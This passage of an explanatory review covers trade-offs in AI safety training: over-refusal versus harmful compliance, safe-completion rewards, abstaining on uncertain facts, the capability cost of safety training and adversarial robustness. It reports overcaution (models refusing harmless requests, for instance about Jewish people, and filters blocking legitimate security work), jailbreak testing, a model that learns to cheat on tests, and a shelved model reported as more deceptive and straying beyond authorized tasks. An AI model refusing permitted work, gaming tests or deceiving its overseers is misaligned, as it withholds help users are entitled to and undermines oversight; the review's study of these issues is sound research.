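| Harmless examples matched to triggers (Xue and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, safeguards removed | 99.9% → 59% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
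| Reasons without stock phrases (Kim and Kim) | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Altered gradients and contrastive learning (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 80% → 27% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

In three of the four rows, harmful compliance rises by only 1 to 7 percentage points, but that is often a large relative increase. Kim and Kim's method halves false refusals but triples harmful compliance on that test set, which a developer who needs failures to be very rare might not accept. The exception is Llama-2, in the last row. It was notorious for refusing too much, so it probably started well short of the trade-off frontier and could refuse much less often without becoming less safe.

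### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods still require the model to sort requests into two kinds. Some requests don't fit neatly into either, because a general answer would be harmless but a detailed one would be dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting firework material from a distance, but refused a request for the same facts in more suspicious wording. It had learned to judge requests by their wording, even though the danger depended on what the answer contained.

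OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, rewards the model according to what it writes. One grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h·s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but earns little because its h is low. Suppose a general explanation with safety advice scores h = 0.6 and s = 1, while a more specific one scores h = 0.9 and s = 0.5. The first earns 0.6 and the second 0.45, so training favors the general explanation. Explaining a refusal well and suggesting alternatives also raises h.

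To isolate the effect of the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with that reward and one to refuse. Both models answered real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, and human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the answers. The reviewers rated 90% of the new-reward model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new-reward model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. Among released models, GPT-5's share was half of o3's, though those two differ in many other ways.

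The remaining errors were also milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 43% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison, however, the new method produced slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, according to automatic grading. This is probably because a model that gives some useful information has more chances to include harmful details than one that refuses.

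These results are hard to compare with the false-refusal rates in other studies because Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Their scale may be the better measure. Cui and colleagues themselves call refusal "a false binary", and a count of refusals treats all partial answers alike, even though some are nearly as useful as a full answer and others are little more useful than a refusal.

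### What recent models do with real requests

Developers' reports on their 2026 models show some improvements in both unsafe compliance and needless refusals, and some trade-offs between them. In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at both handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. The comparison used difficult requests from real users and from testers trying to cause failures. On tests with jailbreaks aimed at hacking, OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59%.

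In hacking-related tests of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic's system card, the model's safety report. Anthropic reports that the larger Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but gave some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

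False refusals seem to persist mainly in security and other technical fields, perhaps because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The ROK-FORTRESS results fit this pattern, since no model kept both errors low. Filters outside the model add to the problem. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

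False refusal rates on test prompts are a poor measure of how often an ordinary user meets a false refusal. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they had to create risky-sounding ones. The measured rate also depends heavily on which prompts are selected. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to pick harmless prompts that lie close to a model's boundary between answering and refusing. Llama-2 models refused few prompts from the general OR-Bench pool but far more of the selected ones.

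A test made up of harmless prompts that sound risky can greatly overstate how often a model refuses harmless requests in general. Suppose that 1 in 200 harmless requests sounds risky, and that a model refuses 30% of those and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The test would give a false refusal rate of 30%, while the rate across all harmless requests would be about 0.16%. Yuan and colleagues' test prompts came from real ChatGPT users, but they were also a selection, of about 9,000 prompts on safety-related topics. For comparison, Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that its filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both harmful and harmless requests.

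A model that refuses few harmless requests on average can still refuse certain people much more often. Nurses, security researchers and crime novelists, for example, often ask questions that sound risky. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with about 9% of harmless prompts overall. The closely related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message expressing the writer's pride in being Jewish.

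### Declining to answer questions of fact

A similar trade-off applies when the unwanted behavior is stating something false. A model can avoid false statements by saying it doesn't know, but it will then decline some questions it would have answered correctly. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions and be 95% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 70% confident on 30 and 30% confident on the other 30. Suppose its confidence is accurate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

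| Rule for answering | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Answer if at least 50% confident | 59 | 11 | 30 |
| Answer if at least 90% confident | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The first restriction removes 21 wrong answers and 9 correct ones, and the second removes another 9 wrong answers and 21 correct ones. Tightening the restriction removes more correct answers for each wrong one because the model drops its most doubtful answers first.

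Where to stop depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, then answering pays only when the model's confidence is above

c / (1 + c)

With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. With c = 0, a guess can never lower the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models score answers this way, giving no more credit for admitting ignorance than for a mistake, and so reward models for guessing.

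As with refusals, a developer can avoid part of the trade-off by making the model better at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model that can answer more questions correctly will have fewer to decline, and one that better predicts whether its answers are right will be better at choosing which to decline. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for agents on research tasks, this kind of prediction doesn't always improve with general ability. If a model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, declining the half of questions it was least confident about would remove half of its errors and half of its correct answers.

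## Does removing unwanted behavior make a model less capable?

Safety training can seriously damage a model's other skills, but how much depends heavily on how developers do the training. In experiments on open models, rewording the training examples or redirecting the updates often recovered more than half of the lost ability, though the models sometimes gave a few more unsafe answers. Strong suppression tends to do more damage than mild suppression. Developers can also lose time when they hold back a model that fails its tests.

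Researchers call the lost ability a safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a remedy for reasoning models, defines it as a simple difference:

safety tax = score before safety training − score after it

If the score stays level or rises, there is no tax. The result depends on the test, so the same training can greatly lower a model's score in mathematics without lowering its score in general knowledge.

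### A bonus in 2022, a tax in 2025

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the test scores of small models but not of large ones. After the training, their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on average on seven standard language and knowledge tests when the prompt contained only the question, and as well as before when it also contained worked examples. The training also made models that already specialized in code better at programming.

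Bai and colleagues thought size helped because larger models forget less when they learn something new. Part of the bonus may have come from better instruction following. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question instead of answering it, and worked examples prevent this by showing the expected format. That would explain why the bonus vanished when the prompt included worked examples.

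In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models: s1.1, LIMO and one that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. They report that all three started from the same Qwen chat model.

The researchers trained each model on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions. The first set, DirectRefusal, paired every question with short, fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal. The second, SafeChain, had answers with long reasoning written by another DeepSeek model. An automatic classifier then judged the trained models' answers to 1,000 new harmful questions, and the researchers measured accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

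| Model | Harmful compliance before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | GPQA accuracy before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal removed most of the harmful compliance but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. The Qwen model had scored 40.4% before reasoning training, and none of the three models scored higher than that after DirectRefusal. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, s1.1 went from 12 correct answers to 4. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but left far more harmful compliance. With SafeChain, LIMO's accuracy fell by eight points and its harmful compliance rose slightly.

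Computing was hardly a cost at all. On eight specialized chips, training s1.1 took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Researchers have since tested several explanations for the loss, most of which suggest that much of it is avoidable.

### Training text in another model's words

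One explanation for the lost capability is that the safety examples don't read like anything the model would write itself, so training on them has to change how the model writes in general, including how it reasons about mathematics. Huang and colleagues suspected this because training on SafeChain, whose examples were written by a DeepSeek model, lowered their DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point. But it also reduced that model's harmful compliance by only about nine points, so the model may have changed less overall.

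Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the target model rewrite each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests before safety training. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are two other sets of safety examples, both of which include reasoning about whether a request is harmful.

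| Safety examples | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | Share of the loss recovered | Unsafe answers, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 0.5% → 3.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 1.6% → 1.9% |

On the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 61% of the loss, but the share of unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks rose from 8.4% to 18%.

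Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. When they kept 600 examples and rewrote a growing share of them, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two figures for 600 original examples (16.4% and 29.0%) don't match, so they probably come from different tests or runs, but both trends are large and in the expected directions.

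Unfamiliar wording may not be the whole cause. DirectRefusal uses the same short reasoning in every example, so rewriting it probably makes the examples more varied as well as more familiar. Recovery was greatest for this set, which suggests that repetition caused some of the damage.

Ten DirectRefusal examples reduced unsafe answers from 62% to 11%, and 1,000 reduced them to 0.5%. If accuracy keeps falling as examples are added, as it did between 100 and 600, getting from 11% to 0.5% reduces accuracy far more than getting from 62% to 11%. With STAR-1, though, ten examples worked about as well as 1,000. In all these cases, the model also refused many harmless requests.

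Xie and colleagues got their best result by training only a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples. Accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%, and unsafe answers fell to 1.3%. This would mean no loss of capability, but the same procedure with the original wording left all three main safety scores unchanged, as if the model had learned nothing. The result needs repeating with other settings.

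Other researchers train without outside text. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model is nudged toward refusal, generates its own safety reasoning, and then trains on it. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the model writes fresh answers throughout training, while a copy of itself guides it token by token. Across five models, this method scored 4.0 points higher on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than ThinkSafe on matched prompts. The gain suggests that familiar text helps most when it comes from the current version of the model, since a model changes during training.

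### Updates that overwrite other skills

A second explanation concerns the weights. Safety training may move them in directions that other skills depend on, in which case the remedy is to block that part of each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this by altering gradients, much as Chen and colleagues did to reduce false refusals. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the error on some other task changes by about

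g_ref · Δθ

where g_ref is that task's gradient. If the two directions are at right angles, the product is zero and the other task is unaffected, at least for small steps. The method therefore takes the safety gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along each protected direction u, which has length 1:

g_new = g − (g·u)u

Suppose a model had only two weights, the safety gradient were (3, 4) and the protected direction were (1, 0). Removing the part of the gradient that lies along the protected direction would leave (0, 4). The step would not affect the protected task, but it would reduce the safety error only 64% as much (16 instead of 25, in arbitrary units). If the safety gradient lay entirely along the protected direction, the new gradient would be zero and the model could not learn.

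Sun and colleagues protected two directions, one calculated from helpful answers and the other from truthful answers. They trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and higher StrongReject scores mean safer responses to harmful requests.

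| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With protected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

Most of the damage was to instruction following, and the method recovered 97% of that loss for Qwen and 60% for Llama. General knowledge had barely declined, and for Qwen it ended slightly lower with the method than without it. For Llama, the gap to a perfect StrongReject score grew from about 0.1 points to 5.5, so only Qwen recovered a large loss without becoming less safe on this test.

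The method protects only what the developer thinks to include. When Sun and colleagues protected only the helpfulness direction, Qwen's score on short factual questions recovered little. When they protected only truthfulness, that score recovered but instruction following got slightly worse. The directions also go out of date. Calculating them once at the start did not improve the factual score, while recalculating them every five steps restored it to its original level.

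Protecting skills this way takes extra computing. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes without the method and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The more common remedy, mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, took 4 hours 5 minutes and weakened the safety training. After supervised training, Qwen's StrongReject score was 70 with the mixture, 87 with protected directions, and 90 with neither.

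### Which lesson comes first

A developer might do safety training first to keep it from damaging reasoning, but the reasoning training that follows can damage safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions, and reasoning training raised this to between 29.5% and 60.4%. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on another test. The Qwen chat model refused 95% of harmful prompts, while the reasoning model s1.1 refused only 49%. s1.1 also scored lower on instruction following, at 37% compared with 77%. The drop in refusals was much smaller, from 96% to 89%, for a reasoning model based on the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

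Reasoning itself accounts for some of this. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) isolated its effect using Qwen3 models, which can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning reasoning on increased the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, with the smallest increase in the largest model (8 billion parameters). These increases are much smaller than the difference between s1.1 and its parent, so the weight changes from reasoning training probably did more harm in s1.1 than reasoning itself did, though the models and tests differ.

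Latif and colleagues used only 30 training prompts to restore some safety to a small reasoning model, which kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. Their method tries random changes to the model's weights and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the directions that score well. However, the same AI model scored the answers in both training and the final test, so part of the gain could reflect quirks in how that model scores answers.

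Agents may behave differently. Plaut's experiments, which earlier showed a straight-line trade-off between safety and helpfulness, also compared the two orders of training. The tasks were mostly legitimate but risky requests, such as one to increase a patient's medication without stating the new dose. Plaut measured how much of the first lesson survived the second:

persistence of safety = [S(safety, then help) − S(help only)] / [S(safety only) − S(help only)]

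Here S is the safety score after the training named in brackets. A value of 1 means later helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84. When helpfulness training came first and safety training second, the equivalent figure was only 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far the training could move the model.

Safety training had the stronger effect whether it came before or after helpfulness training, and changing the order did not recover the lost helpfulness. Plaut could not rule out weak helpfulness training as the explanation. The models started with fairly high helpfulness scores and low safety scores, so safety training had more to change.

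When a method keeps helpfulness and harmlessness updates apart, as Sun and colleagues' does, the order of training seems to affect the balance between the two more than their combined score. *OrthAlign* (2025) reports 88% harmlessness and a 71% helpfulness score when helpfulness was trained last, and 93% and 62% when harmlessness was. The averages of the two scores differ by only about two points.

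### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

The way a model learns to reason may matter more than the order. The s1.1 model learned by imitating written examples. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, compared this method with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. On average, imitation raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

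Their explanation starts from what such training does in the ideal case. It multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning by a weight

w = exp(g/β)

where g is the chance that this reasoning earns the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If s is the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a safe answer, the average safety changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

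The numerator is the covariance, which measures whether safe lines of reasoning tend to get higher or lower weights than unsafe ones. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This assumption is plausible for mathematics problems, but less plausible for a task in which breaking a rule helps the model succeed.

The averages make reinforcement learning look better than it was on the most relevant comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of one set of 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.7%, and imitation raised it to 27.5% in one model and 50.3% in another. But reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics test only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the imitation-trained models scored over 91%. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model less harmful than imitation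 did only because it changed the model less.

The 7-billion-parameter models are better evidence that reasoning can improve without a loss of safety. One gained 14 points in mathematics while its rate of harmful answers rose from 26% to 28%. Another gained 17 points while its rate fell from 63% to 53%. However, both had been pretrained but not trained for chat, and they had little safety to lose, especially the second.

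### Why a small push is cheap and a large one costly

These experiments mostly compare one strength of safety training with none. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) works out how capability loss grows with strength for steering, a simpler technique. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it runs, without changing the weights. Researchers find the vector by comparing activations for good and bad behavior, then multiply it by a strength r.

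The first of their two theorems is about behavior. Let B be the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let B₀ be its value without steering. The theorem assumes that good and bad answers are cleanly separable in the model's last layer, and that the push moves the model toward the good side by some minimum margin Δ. Then

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + artanh(B₀))

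where λ converts the strength r into the size of the change at the last layer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds: each unit of r multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least exp(2Δλ). When good and bad answers are about equally likely, B rises almost in a straight line as r increases. It flattens out as it nears 1.

The second theorem covers questions unrelated to the behavior, such as one about international law. It assumes that the push shifts the scores of the likeliest right and wrong answers at random. If P₀ is the chance of a correct answer without steering, the chance with steering is, with high probability, at most

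P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α(1 − ε)·(1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)]

Here σ is the spread of the random shifts and β is a positive number that depends on the question (unrelated to the β in the previous formula). The most likely answers have a total probability of 1 − ε, and α allows for looseness in the bound.

The r² arises because small random shifts mostly cancel. Suppose the push raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the score of another, equally likely one by x. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, their combined weight grows by a factor of (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, or about 1 + x²/2 for small x. A shift of 0.1 increases that weight by only 0.5% because the rise and fall almost cancel, but a shift of 3 makes it about ten times larger because the answer that rose far outweighs the one that fell.

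The next table applies both formulas to an invented case. Before steering, half of the model's answers are bad, and it gets 80% of unrelated questions right. The values Δλ = 1 and λσβ = 0.5 lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimate, and α(1 − ε) is set to 1 for simplicity.

| Strength r | Bad answers, at most | Correct answers to unrelated questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
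| 0.5 | 27% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 12% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 57% |

The first half unit of strength lowers the rate of bad answers by 23 percentage points and accuracy by half a point. Going from a strength of 3 to 4 lowers the rate of bad answers by only about 0.2 points and accuracy by eight. Each full unit beyond the first still cuts bad answers about sevenfold, but it also lowers accuracy by several points. Reducing bad answers to one in a million would take a strength of about 6.9, at which the model could get no more than 36% of unrelated questions right.

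Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters. They steered the pretrained model toward harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat model toward harmful and racist ones. Behavior followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Accuracy on general knowledge questions and programming was highest when the steering strength was near zero and fell off roughly as a parabola. At a strength of 2.5, the behavior score had changed from negative to positive and the loss of accuracy was still moderate.

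The shapes of the curves support the theory better than the fitted values do. The values of Δλ that fit the curves were between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements of the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4. The bottom rows of the table depend most on the assumption of clean separation, because once most bad answers are gone, the few on the wrong side of the line could make up most of those that remain.

The theorem does not apply directly to training. A single step of preference training resembles a small steering push, but Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning need not disturb other skills at random. Sun and colleagues use protected directions to try to reduce that kind of disturbance.

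### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods suppress something the model has already learned. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, a developer can instead remove the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models still resisted learning the removed material after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

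Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a more modest effect. Filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about dangerous weapons, while preserving its harmless abilities. In Glarou and Jaggi's later work on medical text, described earlier, combining filtering with weight adjustments during pretraining made relearning much slower, which suggests that filtering alone can be improved on.

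Filtering pretraining data avoids the safety tax on reasoning, but it can remove legitimate knowledge. If one document in 1,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would discard about ten harmless documents for every dangerous one. That is only about 1% of all documents, but the losses would fall mostly on subjects such as virology, where harmless and dangerous documents look alike. An average score across many subjects could hide such a loss. Correcting the mistake would also be slow, because pretraining takes weeks or months, whereas Huang and colleagues' safety training took minutes.

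O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if a search tool retrieved it. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing behavior that needs no special knowledge. For example, a model can learn to cheat on a test from the rewards it receives, even if it has never read about cheating.

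Training a model only on safe text does not teach it to refuse. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared different starting points for safety interventions. With ordinary sampling, base models trained on safe text alone were the least safe, and those whose interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest. Adding safety material may reduce capability very little, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic documents that encourage good behavior.

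### Holding a model back

When suppression falls short, a developer can delay a model's release instead of accepting a less capable model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell below the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

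Benchmarks don't measure this loss. A shelved model may score well on every test of ability, but nobody outside the company benefits from it, and the computing used to train it earns nothing until the developer applies what it learned to a later model. In this case the wait was short. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so users had a newer model within about two months of the planned date. A longer delay would increase the loss, especially if competitors with looser standards released their own models in the meantime.

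## Must a model lose accuracy to withstand deliberate attack?

Training a model to withstand attack usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the loss has shrunk as methods have improved, and it may not be inevitable. Researchers have constructed a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. On real photographs, models seem able to be both, though coming close takes far more data and computing than accuracy alone. In one large set of tests, language models kept their accuracy on ordinary inputs, but attackers who used more computing still succeeded more often.

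### Small changes that fool a model

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as cats and trucks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. In the usual test, the attacker can raise or lower every pixel value by up to a limit ε, often 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people barely notice. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker tries to fool it, so subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives a worst-case failure rate for that kind of attack.

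A model can be far more accurate on normal inputs than under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classified 93.8% of new images correctly, but none under attack.

The main remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error L on images x with labels y. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of

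max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ within the limit ε

At each step of adversarial training, the software searches for the change to an image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. In a common setup, the search makes each step take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 43.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.8% to 83.5%.

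*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found a similar conflict, in that smaller alterations could fool the more accurate models. Its fitted curve implies that the alteration needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is only about a third as large as the one needed to fool a model with 60% accuracy.

### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They invented a task in which a classifier must tell two classes apart using one reliable clue and many weak ones. The reliable clue is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a very noisy number that averages slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

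Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each clue alone identifies the class only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable clue.

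If an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.06, the average moves from +0.03 to −0.03 and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time, even though the shift is tiny compared with the noise in any single clue. The reliable clue is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't make one value look like the other.

Combining the clues more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. In 5% of ordinary cases, the reliable clue is wrong and usually contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy must get at least four fifths of these cases right, so it has to follow the weak clues when they disagree with the reliable one. When an attacker shifts the weak clues and the reliable clue is right, the disagreement looks the same. The classifier again follows the weak clues at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy can therefore be at most a fifth of 95%,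 or 19%.

In general, if the reliable clue is right with probability p and standard accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy can be no higher than

δ·p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that ignores the weak clues gets 95% on both measures, and adversarial training finds this classifier in a simple linear version of the task. Each point of standard accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

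However, the bound no longer applies if the reliable clue is always right. People can still recognize most altered photographs, which suggests that photographs contain clues far more reliable than the one in this task.

### Do real images leave room for both?

Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how far apart the categories lie in four image collections. The distance between two images is the largest difference between any pair of corresponding pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different categories were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can change any pixel by at most 0.031. In the other collections, the distance between the closest pairs was 3 to 36 times the attack size, after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

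If images from different categories are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each image to the category that contains the nearest possible image. A picture of a cat altered by less than r is still within r of a cat picture and more than r from any picture in another category, so the answer stays the same. Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such gap because noise makes its classes overlap. The attack in that task is also as large as the distance between the class averages.

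This proof has a large practical gap, because constructing its classifier requires knowing every possible image in each category. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for one family of tasks, no method can reliably learn a robust classifier from the data, even though a perfectly robust one always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn.

The experimental results are mixed. The table compares ordinary training with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs. The attack size differs between collections.

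| Images and network | Standard accuracy, ordinary → TRADES | Robust accuracy, ordinary → TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.2% → 97.5% | 59.8% → 93.7% |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.5% → 99.6% | 86.0% → 98.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% → 88.9% | 7.9% → 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% → 84.5% | 0% → 48.6% |

The larger network lost no accuracy on digits, so the trade-off isn't universal. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training produced a network that was about 93% robust on its training images but 43.5% robust on new ones, so it had the capacity to be robust but didn't generalize.

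Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalize. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so that network had not yet reached the point where improving one requires lowering the other. But with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

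Later progress supports the view that much of the loss came from the methods. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model reached 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, against a stronger set of attacks. Its standard accuracy almost matched that of Yang and colleagues' ordinary network, which had no robustness. But by 2024 the best ordinary classifiers scored close to 100%, so the robust model's standard accuracy was still about six points lower.

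### More data and larger models

Robustness can also require more training data. In an invented example, images have 10,000 pixels, each averaging +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple program reverses the signs of the training images from the second class, then averages all the training images. It multiplies each pixel of a new image by the corresponding pixel of this average and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it chooses the first class.

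A single training image gives about 99.99% standard accuracy, because the errors in 10,000 learned values mostly cancel out. But an attacker who can shift each pixel by 0.5 can choose each shift's direction so that the errors add up. Under attack, accuracy is close to zero with one training image, barely better than chance with five, and over 99% with ten.

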